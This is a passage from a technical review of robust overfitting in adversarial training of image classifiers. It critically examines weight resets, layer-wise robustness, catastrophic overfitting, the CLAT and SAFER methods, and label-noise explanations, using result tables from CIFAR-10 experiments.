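| Resets only | 52.32 | 48.86 | 3.46 | 47.72 | 44.63 | 3.09 |
| Weight averaging only | not given | not given | not given | 49.92 | 43.82 | 6.10 |
| Resets and averaging | 55.41 | 52.80 | 2.61 | 50.89 | 49.30 | 1.59 |
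| Resets, averaging and consistency loss | 56.68 | 56.46 | 0.22 | 51.37 | 51.28 | 0.09 |

The resets alone cut the best-to-last gap by 56% under PGD-20 and by 40% under AutoAttack. This is the study's best evidence that interfering with the later stages reduces robust overfitting. But the network still lost 3.46 points under PGD-20 after its peak, so early stopping without resets would have given a more robust network.

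The resets also left the best score unchanged to two decimal places under both attacks, probably because both rows of the table report the same checkpoints, saved before any reset. In Rice and colleagues' main experiment, the best checkpoint came shortly after the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, and FOMO makes its first reset at epoch 105 (or 110, according to the pseudocode). If the checkpoints are the same, the resets slowed the later decline but never produced a better network than the one saved before they began.

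The final score with resets alone may be slightly too low, however, because the pseudocode schedules a reset at epoch 200, the last epoch of training. This would leave the network only one epoch to recover before the final measurement. Part of the apparent benefit of adding weight averaging could therefore come from softening the effect of this late reset.

On top of the resets, averaging added 3.09 points to the best PGD-20 score and the consistency loss added another 1.27, raising it from 52.32% to 56.68%. The resets contributed 4.42 points, or about 37%, of the 12.02-point rise in the final score. Under AutoAttack, their share was 23%.

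These shares depend on the order in which Ramkumar and colleagues added the parts, because resets and averaging appear to reinforce each other. Under AutoAttack, resets alone raised the final score by 2.03 points and averaging alone by 1.22, a total of 3.25, but together they raised it by 6.70. Averaging without resets slightly widened the gap, to 6.10 points, because it helped the best checkpoint more than the last. A plausible explanation is that the average takes in more and more overfitted weights as training continues, unless something like the resets limits the overfitting. Ramkumar and colleagues don't describe the settings of the averaging-only run, though, so it may have differed from the others in more than the lack of resets.

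The ablation doesn't include a run with averaging and the consistency loss but no resets, so it doesn't show how much the complete method depends on changing the later stages. Another method in the comparison suggests that the resets might not be essential. KD+SWA, which Tianlong Chen and colleagues proposed in 2020, trains a network to imitate two previously trained networks and averages the new network's weights. It doesn't single out any stage, but it scored 49.87% under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint and 49.74% at its last, a gap of only 0.13 points. Learning from another network's predictions while averaging weights can therefore almost close the gap between checkpoints without any resets. FOMO was still about 1.5 points more robust than KD+SWA, but it's unclear whether the resets are the reason.

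The resets could also work for a reason unrelated to their location. A network that loses some of its weights every five epochs may settle on a solution that tolerates random changes to its weights. Ramkumar and colleagues added random noise to all the weights of finished networks and found that accuracy on the training images fell more gradually with FOMO than with standard adversarial training. They interpret this as a sign of a flatter minimum, a region where the loss rises slowly as the weights change. But they tested the complete method, so the flatness could come from the resets, from averaging or from both.

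### Resetting one stage at a time

The ablation always resets the same two stages, so it can't show whether resetting other stages would work just as well. Ramkumar and colleagues tested this separately on a PreActResNet-18, resetting 50% of the weights in one stage at a time and tracking robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 training and test images.

Resets in the early stages often lowered robust test accuracy and did little to limit robust training accuracy, so the robust generalisation gap grew. Resets in stages 3 and 4 limited training accuracy and reduced the gap. Ramkumar and colleagues conclude that the later stages have more capacity to memorise the training data, while the early stages learn features that apply more generally, so losing them does more harm. FOMO therefore resets only the later stages.

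They present these results as training curves and give no final scores for the individual stages, so the size of the difference is hard to judge. They also don't say how often they reset the weights in this test, or whether averaging and the consistency loss were active. The frequency matters a great deal when half of a stage is reset. In another experiment, they varied the share of weights in each reset from 3% to 50% and the interval between resets from 1 to 25 epochs. At short intervals, small resets worked well, but large ones made the network difficult to train. A 50% reset could therefore harm a stage simply because the stage had too little time to recover.

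The fall in test accuracy after an early reset shows that the network relies on its early stages. Those stages could still contribute to overfitting, because a reset could remove some overfitting and still lower test accuracy if it also destroyed useful features.

### Half of a stage is not a fixed amount

The result for training accuracy may simply be due to stage size, since half of stage 4 contains 57 times as many weights as half of stage 1. Stage 1 of a PreActResNet-18 has four convolutional layers with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 3-by-3 filters, which makes 4 × 64 × 64 × 9 = 147,456 weights. Stage 4 has one 3-by-3 layer from 256 to 512 channels, three from 512 to 512 and a 1-by-1 convolution on the shortcut, which makes 1,179,648 + 7,077,888 + 131,072 = 8,388,608. The table lists the number of weights in each of the four stages, leaving out the few thousand parameters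 of the normalisation layers. The last column shows what percentage of each stage contains as many weights as half of stage 1.

| Stage | Weights | Share of the network (%) | Weights in a 50% reset | Share that matches half of stage 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 147,456 | 1.3 | 73,728 | 50 |
| 2 | 524,288 | 4.7 | 262,144 | 14 |
| 3 | 2,097,152 | 18.8 | 1,048,576 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 8,388,608 | 75.1 | 4,194,304 | 0.9 |

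A 50% reset of stage 1 changes less than 1% of the network's weights, and the rest may be able to compensate and fit the training images just as closely. A 50% reset of stage 4 changes more than a third of the weights. The difference in training accuracy could therefore come from the number of weights reset rather than from a special tendency of later layers to overfit.

The standard version of FOMO resets weights only in stages 3 and 4, which together hold 94% of the network's weights. If Ramkumar and colleagues had drawn the same number of weights from the entire network, about 94% of them would have come from those two stages anyway. So the ablation does not establish that restricting the resets to the later stages made any difference. WideResNet-34-10 is similarly uneven, with about 2.1, 8.8 and 35.2 million weights in its three stages.

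The position of the reset weights in the network seems to matter to some extent, as well as their number. At 3.5%, a standard FOMO reset changes about 367,000 weights in stages 3 and 4, and this substantially reduced robust overfitting. Half of stage 2 is about 262,000 weights, or 71% as many. If only the number mattered, resetting half of stage 2 should have helped noticeably too, but Ramkumar and colleagues report a benefit only for stages 3 and 4. This comparison is rough, because the two experiments may have used different intervals between resets.

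The number of weights reset also can't explain why early resets lowered test accuracy, since they changed far fewer weights. One reason early resets can do so much damage is that each weight in stage 1 acts at 32 × 32 = 1,024 positions in the image, compared with 16 in stage 4. As a result, the stages need almost the same amount of computation, about 151 million multiplications per image in stage 1 and 134 million in each of the others. Measured by computation, resetting half of any stage is therefore about the same size of intervention.

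A weight's influence also depends on what its layer does. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019) tests how well a trained network withstands changes to whole layers and finds that the layers play different roles. The same number of weights can therefore have a much larger effect in one layer than in another, so matching the stages by number of weights alone would not make the comparison fair.

Layer-by-layer studies don't always point to the later layers. *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that the earlier layers become distorted first and most severely in catastrophic overfitting, the sudden failure of single-step training. This is a different problem from robust overfitting and was measured differently, but the result shows that the largest layers don't necessarily look responsible for every kind of overfitting.

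### What a matched comparison would need

A fair test would reset one stage at a time and match the resets across stages in at least two ways. The first is by number of weights, using the shares in the last column of the table. The second is by immediate effect, measured by the fall in robust training accuracy. Ramkumar and colleagues already use this measure to define forgetting, as a step that lowers robust training accuracy without reducing it to the level of an untrained network. An experimenter could adjust the share of weights reset in each stage until every reset caused the same initial fall, say ten points, and then compare how much the network overfitted afterwards.

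All runs would need the same interval between resets. None should use averaging or a consistency loss, because either could hide differences between the stages. A control run should spread the same number of resets over the whole network. The results should include each run's best and final robust test accuracy under AutoAttack, over several seeds.

If later stages still stood out under both kinds of matching, their position in the network would be the better explanation. Size would be the better explanation if the difference disappeared once the resets changed equal numbers of weights. Repeating the 50% resets on a residual network trained with the same number of channels in every stage could also separate the two explanations, because its early and later stages would have almost equal numbers of weights. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have made any of these comparisons.

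## Are the layers that overfit the ones that attacks exploit?

Regularising or resetting the later layers, as RAT and FOMO do, reduces robust overfitting. Yet in other experiments on similar networks, the early layers matter most for robustness. These experiments measure different things. A layer overfits if its training raises robust accuracy on the training images but lowers it on new ones. An attack disturbs a layer if it moves the layer's activations far from their values on the unaltered image. A layer provides robustness if the network becomes easier to fool once that layer loses its adversarial training.

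A layer can provide robustness, overfit, or show a large disturbance under attack without doing the other two. If the filters in the first layer damp small perturbations equally well on training and test images, that layer provides robustness without overfitting. The last layer may show a large disturbance simply because its input is already distorted.

### Which layers provide robustness?

Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, retrained parts of ResNets and VGG networks (an older convolutional design without shortcuts). They split each network into six modules, which in a ResNet are the first convolution, the four stages and the classifier. They first trained the whole network on either ordinary or attacked images. Then they reset all the modules before or after a cut-off and retrained them on the other type of image, with the rest frozen.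 On CIFAR-10, they trained against seven-step PGD with ε = 8/255 and tested with 200 steps.

The networks were robust only when the early modules had gone through adversarial training. Retraining the first two modules of an adversarially trained network on ordinary images removed its robustness but had little effect on its ordinary accuracy. In a layer-by-layer version with ResNet-18, the gains from adversarial retraining levelled off after about seven layers. Siddiqui and Breuel conclude that retraining the early layers is "both necessary and sufficient" for robustness. Their ImageNet results are less clear-cut because the middle stages of a ResNet-50 also mattered. But they trained that network with single-step attacks and a smaller budget, so the dataset may not be the only reason for the difference.

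Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow (2022), in *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness*, ran a similar test on CIFAR-10 and published the accuracy at every cut-off. Their ResNet has 11.2 million weights and the same four stages as ResNet-18. They trained it against 10-step PGD and tested it against 100-step PGD, both with ε = 8/255. The table gives robust test accuracy when only one part of the network had adversarial training. The part trained first stayed frozen while the other part trained from scratch. The early part always includes the first convolution.

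| Early part | Only early part adversarial, trained first (%) | Only early part adversarial, trained last (%) | Only later part adversarial, trained first (%) | Only later part adversarial, trained last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 1.43 | 13.58 | 0.21 | 43.10 |
| Stages 1–2 | 12.47 | 29.83 | 0.00 | 17.45 |
| Stages 1–3 | 29.34 | 45.81 | 0.05 | failed to learn |

The fully adversarially trained network reached 48.38%, and the fully ordinarily trained one 0%. Adversarially training the first three stages therefore made the network almost as robust as full adversarial training did, even with stage 4 trained ordinarily and frozen. Adversarially training only stage 4 failed completely, although it is by far the largest stage.

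But stage 1 was neither necessary nor sufficient. With an ordinary stage 1, the network still reached 43.10% if the later stages trained last and could adapt to it. If stage 1 trained last, the same combination of ordinary and adversarial parts reached only 0.21%. So how much robustness a layer provides depends partly on whether the other layers could compensate during training. Siddiqui and Breuel's stages don't correspond exactly to these, because they used the standard ImageNet version of ResNet, which shrinks a 32×32 image to 8×8 before stage 1.

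Bakiskan and colleagues base their main claim largely on the loss, which fell steeply as they adversarially trained the first few layers. When they trained the early part first, adversarial training up to stage 1 lowered the loss on attacked images from 38.1 to 19.8, but robust accuracy rose only to 1.43%. A loss of 19.8 still corresponds to a probability of about two in a billion for the correct label, so the network still misclassified nearly all attacked images, though with less confidence.

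Their single-layer experiment is better evidence. They retrained one layer of the adversarially trained ResNet on ordinary images and froze the rest. Robust accuracy fell from 48.38% to 14.09% when they retrained the first convolution, and to 39.17% for the last. The first convolution has fewer than 10,000 weights and the last has about 2.4 million, so size can't explain this result. When they retrained the same layers adversarially, robust accuracy was still 48.14% and 46.75%, which rules out the retraining itself as the main cause. They ran each experiment only once, but the 25-point difference between the two layers is far larger than the variation between neighbouring cut-offs in their control runs.

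None of this shows which layers overfit. To limit the overfitting that Rice and colleagues had described, Bakiskan and colleagues stopped training their ResNet five epochs after lowering the learning rate. Its early layers provided robustness, but the network had had little time to overfit.

### Which layers does an attack disturb?

Bakiskan and colleagues also measured how a perturbation grows on its way through the network. For each layer they computed a perturbation-to-signal ratio,

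$$\mathrm{PSR}_l=\frac{\lVert f_l(x)-f_l(x+e)\rVert_p}{\lVert f_l(x)\rVert_p}$$

where f_l(x) is the layer's output for an image x and e is the attack's change to the image. A ratio of 0.1 means that the attack changes the output by a tenth of its original size.

In the ordinary network, the ratio grew rapidly from layer to layer, while adversarial training limited its growth. The gap between the two networks widened fastest in the early layers and more slowly after that. This may also explain why stage 4 couldn't learn robustness on its own, since the three ordinarily trained stages before it had already enlarged the perturbation.

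Siddiqui and Breuel found the same pattern when they plotted activations from ordinary and attacked images in two dimensions. In an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, the two sets differed after the first stage and hardly overlapped after the fourth. In an adversarially trained network, they overlapped closely at every stage. The disturbance is therefore largest in the later layers, but its size depends mostly on what happens in the early layers.

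### Catastrophic overfitting starts in the early layers

Catastrophic overfitting occurs in training with single-step attacks such as FGSM. The network only has to resist the one change such an attack makes, and it can learn to do so without becoming robust to other changes within the budget. Accuracy under PGD then falls from its peak to almost zero within a few updates.

Lin and colleagues examined this collapse in a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, trained using FGSM with a random start and ε = 16/255. They added random noise to the weights of layers 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17 separately and measured how much the loss changed. Before the collapse, noise in the early layers had less effect than noise in the later ones. As the collapse began, the early layers became sensitive first, and afterwards they were the most sensitive. A fixed difference between the layers, such as their size, can't account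 for this reversal.

The largest singular values of the early layers' filters also nearly tripled. A singular value measures how strongly a layer stretches its input in one direction, so a few directions had come to dominate. Lin and colleagues attribute this to "pseudo-robust shortcuts", their term for patterns carried by certain large weights that let the network resist the single-step attack without learning to resist stronger ones.

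To test this idea, they removed weights from layers 1 to 5 of a collapsed network. Removing small weights changed almost nothing. Removing the largest 10% lowered accuracy under FGSM by 22 points, from about 26%, and raised accuracy under PGD to 2.65%. Doing the same in layers 14 to 17 had less effect, even though those layers contain about 55 times as many weights.

The experiment locates the weights the network used against FGSM, but it is weak evidence that removing them restores robustness, because an accuracy of 2.65% is still far below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. The starting figure of 26% also fits poorly with the paper's description of shortcuts that defend perfectly against single-step attacks.

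### Perturbing the early layers more

Lin and colleagues then designed a training method, Layer-Aware Adversarial Weight Perturbation (LAP), to stop the shortcuts from forming. Like AWP, it shifts the weights during training, but the shift is larger in earlier layers:

$$\lambda_l=\beta\left(1-\left(\frac{\ln l}{\ln(L+1)}\right)^{\gamma}\right)$$

Here l is the layer's number, L is the total number of layers, β sets the overall strength and γ is 0.3. In an 18-layer network, layer 1 receives the full strength β, layer 2 about 35% of it, layer 5 about 17% and layer 18 about 0.5%. The length of the shift is λ times the size of the weights. Unlike AWP, LAP doesn't remove each shift after the update, so shifts accumulate in the weights. It also uses the same gradient computation to change both the image and the weights, which adds only 7% to the training time.

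The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at the end of 30 epochs, averaged over three seeds.

| Training | ε = 8/255 (%) | ε = 12/255 (%) | ε = 16/255 (%) | ε = 32/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start | 42.88 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The same with LAP | 43.14 | 26.04 | 15.69 | 8.04 |
| Ten-step PGD | 46.37 | 33.13 | 21.98 | 10.88 |

LAP prevented the collapse at every budget, but PGD training, which took about five times as long, remained more robust.

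The emphasis on early layers seems to help mainly with ordinary accuracy. At 16/255, standard AWP still ended at 0% robust accuracy. A version of LAP that kept the shifts but didn't favour the early layers avoided the collapse, with 12.53% robust accuracy, but its ordinary accuracy was 30.00%, compared with 64.83% for LAP. Perturbing layer 1 alone failed. Replacing the adversarial shifts with random ones gave 11.22% robust accuracy, which suggests that the shifts don't have to target particular shortcuts to prevent the collapse.

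### Why both findings can be true

A network in catastrophic overfitting loses its robustness to PGD on both training and new images. It has learned to resist the training attack without becoming robust, and this plausibly happens in the early layers because they process the perturbation first. In robust overfitting, robustness falls only on new images, which would fit a failure in later layers that associate features with the labels of particular images.

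Lin and colleagues studied sensitivity to weight noise at a perturbation budget of 16/255, whereas most of the evidence for the later layers comes from activations, resets and regularisation at 8/255. Rice and colleagues showed that single-step training can also produce robust overfitting without a collapse. A network could therefore have early layers prone to catastrophic overfitting and later layers prone to robust overfitting, but no experiment here has measured both in the same network.

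### Choosing layers that amplify an attack

Some training methods use a score to choose which layers to train. Gopal, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness with CLAT*, score each layer by how much it amplifies a perturbation. They first define the weakness of the features at layer i:

$$W_\varepsilon(F_i)=\frac{1}{N_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sup_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\lVert F_i(x+\delta)-F_i(x)\rVert_2\right]$$

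F_i(x) is the network's output up to layer i, and N_i is the number of values in it. The layer's criticality is then

$$C_i=\frac{W_\varepsilon(F_i)}{W_\varepsilon(F_{i-1})}$$

so a layer that doubles the weakness of the features it receives scores 2. Finding the worst perturbation for each layer would be expensive, so the program runs one PGD attack on the network's final output and uses the same perturbation for every layer.

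CLAT starts from a partly trained network, typically after 50 epochs of PGD training. It freezes all but the most critical layers, about 5% of the total, and recalculates the criticality scores every ten epochs. It trains the selected layers to classify unaltered images correctly and to produce similar activations with and without an attack. The table lists the layers CLAT selects first on CIFAR-10, in order of criticality, and the accuracy under AutoAttack with ε = 0.03, slightly less than 8/255.

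| Network | Layers selected first | PGD training (%) | With CLAT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 39, 14, 1, 3, 88 | 47.56 | 49.91 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 4, 17, 1, 59 | 54.32 | 57.64 |
| ResNet-50 | 34, 41, 48 | 46.22 | 49.45 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 26, 1 | 51.50 | 52.88 |
| VGG-19 | 9 | 40.42 | 41.72 |
| ResNet-18 | 11 | 40.48 | 42.86 |

The baselines for these gains of 1.3 to 3.3 points may be weak. Ramkumar and colleagues trained a similar network, PreActResNet-18, with plain PGD training, and its best checkpoint reached 47.72% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost five points above ResNet-18 with CLAT. Gopal and colleagues report the lowest accuracy from at least ten runs, which may explain part of the difference.

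The scores aren't fully comparable between layers either. If every output value changes by the same amount, the norm of the change grows only with the square root of N_i, so dividing by N_i gives higher weakness scores to layers with fewer output values. In a ResNet-18, the first layer of each new stage has half as many output values as the layer before. If the attack changes every value equally in both layers, the later layer's criticality is about 1.4 times what it would be if they were the same size. CLAT also ranks layer 1 against the others, although layer 1's score is its weakness rather than a ratio because it has no preceding layer.

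When CLAT trained the least critical layers of ResNet-18 instead of the most critical ones, accuracy under AutoAttack was 40.91%, slightly higher than with PGD training. Training randomly chosen layers gave only 33.50%. If criticality were the main reason for CLAT's gain, random layers should do better than the least critical ones. Gopal and colleagues chose the best number of layers for the least-critical test but don't say whether they did so for the random one, so the two results may not be comparable. Part of CLAT's gain probably comes from its different training loss, whichever layers it selects.

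### Choosing layers with a steep loss

In 2025 the same group introduced a related method for vision transformers. Gopal, Yang and colleagues, in *SAFER*, score each layer by its sharpness, the largest rise in adversarial loss that a small change to that layer's weights can cause:

$$\gamma_i=\sum_{x\in B}\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|_2\le\rho}\big[L_{\mathrm{adv}}(w_i+\epsilon,x)-L_{\mathrm{adv}}(w_i,x)\big]\ \propto\ \sum_{x\in B}\left\lVert\frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{adv}}(w_i,x)}{\partial w_i}\right\rVert_2\ \text{(approximately)}$$

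Here B is a batch of training images, w_i are the layer's weights and ρ limits the size of the change. SAFER uses the approximation on the right, which measures the slope of the loss rather than its curvature. It also doesn't correct for the number of weights, so larger layers may score higher simply because they have more gradients to add up.

SAFER trains only the sharpest layers, about 5% of the total, and freezes the rest. It uses sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which computes each update at weights shifted to raise the loss, and it reselects the layers every ten epochs. In DeiT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, the five sharpest layers on CIFAR-10 were, in order, 11, 10, 13, 8 and 16, and SAFER trained layers 11 and 10. The table compares SAFER with ordinary PGD training and with the same procedure on random layers, using CIFAR-10 and ε = 0.03.

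| Network | PGD training, PGD-20 (%) | Random layers, PGD-20 (%) | SAFER, PGD-20 (%) | PGD training, AutoAttack (%) | Random layers, AutoAttack (%) | SAFER, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 48.10 | 65.46 | 68.50 | 43.62 | 45.38 | 50.12 |
| ViT-S | 50.86 | 64.35 | 68.89 | 46.37 | 46.19 | 50.12 |
| Swin-B | 50.19 | 49.72 | 53.65 | 46.89 | 44.38 | 52.00 |

The gains of about 20 points under PGD-20 are misleading, because PGD-20 evidently misses many successful attacks on the SAFER network. With SAFER, DeiT-Tiny's accuracy is 18 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20, while the gap after ordinary training is 4.5 points. Under AutoAttack, the gains are between 3.8 and 6.5 points, and the choice of layers matters more, because random layers give little or no improvement.

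SAFER also improved on CLAT in the two convolutional networks that Gopal and colleagues tested, by 1.6 points in ResNet-18 and 1.9 in WideResNet-34-10. This comparison needs caution because the CLAT results in the SAFER paper match those in the earlier CLAT paper to two decimals, although the earlier paper used ten-step PGD and the SAFER paper reports 20 steps. The WideResNet-34-10 baseline also rose from 55.40% to 57.40% between the papers, so CLAT's original gain over the baseline became a small loss.

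### Do the selected layers match those blamed for robust overfitting?

The layers that overfit only partly match the ones that attacks exploit. Layer 11, one of the five layers CLAT finds most critical in ResNet-18, must be in stage 3, because CLAT trains about 590,000 weights at a time, the size of a stage 3 layer with 256 input and 256 output channels. This agrees with FOMO, which resets stages 3 and 4. But the other four critical layers are 10, 4, 2 and 12, of which 4 and 2 are in stage 1 and none are in stage 4. By epoch 90, CLAT had switched from layer 11 to layer 4. In WideResNet-34-10, the critical layers also include both a late layer and the first one.

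The layers SAFER chooses in DeiT-Tiny, 10 and 11, fit the later-layer account no better. The network has 12 blocks, each with at least an attention layer and a small fully connected network, so these layers are in its first half.

Neither score measures overfitting directly. A layer can have high criticality without overfitting if it amplifies attacks as much on test images as on training images. Sharpness has a closer theoretical link to overfitting, but SAFER calculates it from training images alone. Comparing each score on training and test images at both the best and last checkpoints would show whether the selected layers are the ones that overfit.

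CLAT's test with a fixed selection of layers suggests that whether a layer overfits may depend less on its location than on how long it keeps training. When Gopal and colleagues trained the same three layers of ResNet-50 throughout, instead of reselecting every ten epochs, accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 fell from 59.54% to 54.22%, below the 56.35% of ordinary PGD training. They attribute this to overfitting but give no training accuracies to confirm it. If they are right, a network can overfit through about 3% of its weights.

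## Which labels and examples are memorised, and where?

Some explanations attribute robust overfitting to memorisation, meaning that the network learns the labels of individual training images instead of patterns that apply to new images. Researchers disagree about which images matter. They have proposed images whose labels are too certain once an attack has altered the images, images that are hard for the network, and images on which its loss is already small.

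### Can a network memorise random labels under attack?

Random labels leave no pattern to learn, so a network can fit them only by memorising them. Networks can do this in ordinary training. Yinpeng Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested whether they can also do it in adversarial training, in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, using CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-28-10 and a ten-step PGD attack with ε = 8/255. PGD training failed to learn the random labels, but TRADES reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the network has enough capacity to memorise them even under attack.

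Yinpeng Dong and colleagues trace the failure to unstable gradients. They prove that

$$\lVert\nabla_\theta J(\theta_1)-\nabla_\theta J(\theta_2)\rVert_2\ \le\ \lVert\nabla_\theta L(\theta_1)-\nabla_\theta L(\theta_2)\rVert_2+2\varepsilon K$$

where J is the loss on the attacked image, L is the loss on the unaltered image, and K limits how fast the gradient of L can change as the image changes. If two sets of weights are almost identical, the first term on the right is close to zero, but the gradients of J can still differ by up to 2εK because the worst perturbation may be different.

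The bound only allows such jumps, so they also measured how the gradient changed. Close to the initial weights, it changed abruptly in PGD training and more smoothly in TRADES. They then started PGD training with most of the loss weight on unaltered images and gradually shifted it to attacked ones. With this change, PGD training memorised the random labels too, which is good evidence that the obstacle was optimisation and not capacity.

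The ability to memorise random labels doesn't predict robust overfitting. Networks trained with TRADES memorise random labels more readily than those trained with PGD, yet they overfit less when the labels are correct. For a ResNet-18 trained on SVHN, accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 1.5 points from the best checkpoint to the last with TRADES, compared with 8.4 points with PGD training.

### Labels that are too certain

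Adversarial training normally uses one-hot labels, which give probability 1 to the correct class and 0 to every other class. Yinpeng Dong and colleagues argue that these labels are too certain for some attacked images. If an image already lies near the boundary between two classes, the worst change within the budget brings it even closer to the other class, but its label still gives the correct class probability 1. They think the network memorises these labels late in training, and that this causes robust overfitting.

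They offer two pieces of evidence. Robust overfitting didn't occur at small perturbation budgets, where an attacked image stays close to the original. And when they trained two networks from different random seeds, largely the same images had a high loss in both. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.85, which means that for about 92% of image pairs, the same image was harder for both networks. This shows that difficulty comes mostly from the data, but not that the labels cause it. A photograph of a cat in an unusual pose can be hard to classify even though its label is clearly correct.

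Chengyu Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, explain more precisely how a label can stop fitting an image. They treat the true label as a set of probabilities, one for each class. Suppose a training set contains 100 nearly identical photographs of a cat, each with a true probability of 1 for "cat", and an attack alters them so that this probability falls to 0.9. If labels were drawn from the new probabilities, about ten would not be "cat". Adversarial training keeps the original label for all 100 images, so about 10% of the labels are wrong by their definition.

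These labels are wrong, though, only in that they push the network towards complete certainty. "Cat" is still the most probable class for every image, so a network that answers "cat" each time does as well as possible. By contrast, a cat labelled as a truck would force the network to learn a false answer.

Chengyu Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on this label noise:

$$p_e\ \ge\ \frac{\varepsilon\,\sigma_m}{2L}\,(1-q)\;-\;\frac{\sigma_M\,\varepsilon^2}{4}\;-\;s$$

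Here q is the average true probability of the assigned label before the attack, and L limits how quickly the true probability of the correct class changes with the image. The smallest and largest curvatures of that probability are σ_m and σ_M. The last term, s = √(ln(2/δ) / 2N), allows for sampling error, where N is the number of images and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. A larger budget or more ambiguous images can raise the guaranteed noise. If every unaltered image is unambiguous, q is 1, the first term disappears and the bound no longer guarantees any noise. The cat example starts from unambiguous images, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The proof also assumes that the curvature is positive in every direction, which is hard to check for real photographs.

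Their experiments are more persuasive. They used an adversarially trained network to perturb 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, then trained a WideResNet-28-5 on these fixed images in the ordinary way. The network clearly overfitted at ε = 16/255. It did not overfit on the unaltered images or on images with random Gaussian noise, even at a noise level of 80/255. Adversarially perturbed images can therefore cause overfitting without an attack that adapts to the network during training. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because adversarial perturbations also add patterns associated with other classes, which random noise does not.

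They also found that robust overfitting depends on how ambiguous the training images are. They ranked the images by the probability that a group of networks gave to the correct label, and trained on the highest-ranked ones at ε = 8/255. Overfitting weakened as the average probability rose, as the bound predicts. But images with a high probability are also easier to classify, so difficulty could explain this result just as well.

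Ordinary training with noisy labels characteristically shows epoch-wise double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again. Rice and colleagues had treated double descent as separate from robust overfitting. Chengyu Dong and colleagues trained for far longer than usual, at a fixed learning rate, and saw the robust test error of a WideResNet-28-5 fall again after about 1,000 epochs. A medium-sized network only overfitted, and a small one kept improving. Ordinary training with noisy labels shows the same dependence on network size. This supports the comparison but does not show that noisy labels are the cause in both cases.

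Wrong labels in the dataset itself are a separate problem. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports that fitting such labels makes a network much easier to attack, while its error on unaltered images grows far more slowly. Correcting the dataset's labels wouldn't change how adversarial training labels attacked images.

### Softening the labels

If one-hot labels cause the overfitting, less certain ones should reduce it. Yinpeng Dong and colleagues do this with temporal ensembling, an existing method from semi-supervised learning. For each training image, the program keeps a running average p of the network's predictions on the unaltered image. It updates the average once per epoch and penalises predictions on the attacked image that stray from it:

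$$p\leftarrow 0.9\,p+0.1\,f_\theta(x),\qquad L_{\mathrm{total}}=L(\theta,x+\delta,y)+w\,\lVert f_\theta(x+\delta)-\hat p\rVert_2^2$$

where p̂ is p rescaled so that its entries add up to 1. The weight w rises gradually to 30.

Suppose the average prediction for an image is 60% cat and 40% dog. Changing the prediction for the attacked image from these values to 100% cat would lower the ordinary loss by 0.51 but add 30 × (0.4² + 0.4²) = 9.6 to the penalty, so training discourages the network from becoming certain. If the network classifies an image confidently without an attack, the average is close to the one-hot label, and a confident prediction for the attacked image adds little to the penalty.

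Chengyu Dong and colleagues instead take new labels from a network that has already gone through adversarial training, the teacher. Its predictions on the attacked image are first softened by a temperature T, which divides the network's outputs before they become probabilities, and then mixed with the original label:

$$\text{new label}=\lambda\,f_{\mathrm{teacher}}(x+\delta;T)+(1-\lambda)\,\text{one-hot label}$$

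For CIFAR-10, T is 1.47 and λ is 0.8. If there were only two classes and the teacher gave "cat" 90%, the temperature would lower this to about 82%, and mixing would raise it to about 85%. Both settings come from a search for the values that best predict the labels of attacked validation images. Those images presumably keep their original labels, so the search measures how reliable the teacher is on new images, not whether the attack has changed what an image depicts.

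The table gives robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with ε = 8/255. The first four rows use a ResNet-18, and the others use a PreActResNet-18.

| Study | Training | Best (%) | Last (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yinpeng Dong and colleagues | PGD training | 47.74 | 41.84 | 5.90 |
| Yinpeng Dong and colleagues | Label smoothing | 49.02 | 44.39 | 4.63 |
| Yinpeng Dong and colleagues | Co-teaching | 49.60 | 48.49 | 1.11 |
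| Yinpeng Dong and colleagues | Temporal ensembling | 50.59 | 49.62 | 0.97 |
| Chengyu Dong and colleagues | PGD training | 47.35 | 41.42 | 5.93 |
| Chengyu Dong and colleagues | Teacher's labels, T = 2 and λ = 0.5 | 48.76 | 46.33 | 2.43 |
| Chengyu Dong and colleagues | Teacher's labels, fitted T and λ | 49.05 | 48.80 | 0.25 |

Label smoothing moves the same small share of probability to the other classes for every image. It left most of the gap in place, at least at the strength tested, so softer labels seem to help mainly when they suit the individual image. The fitted teacher's labels also cut the gap on CIFAR-100 from 5.04 points to 0.12 and removed the 1.80-point gap on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

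These results fit the label explanation but don't establish it. Temporal ensembling also pulls the predictions for attacked and unaltered images together, as FOMO's consistency loss does, which could help even if the original labels are correct.

### The case against hard examples

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, put the blame on hard images, whatever the reason for their difficulty. They average an image's loss under attack over all epochs and compare the result with the rest of the training set:

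$$d(x)=P\big(\bar L(x)<\bar L(\tilde x)\big)+\tfrac12\,P\big(\bar L(x)=\bar L(\tilde x)\big)$$

where x̃ is a random training image and L̄ is the average loss. An image with a lower average loss than 80% of the others scores about 0.8. Despite the name "difficulty", the easiest images score close to 1 and the hardest close to 0. Some of the hardest CIFAR-10 images are ambiguous or even carry the wrong label, so this explanation overlaps with the one based on labels.

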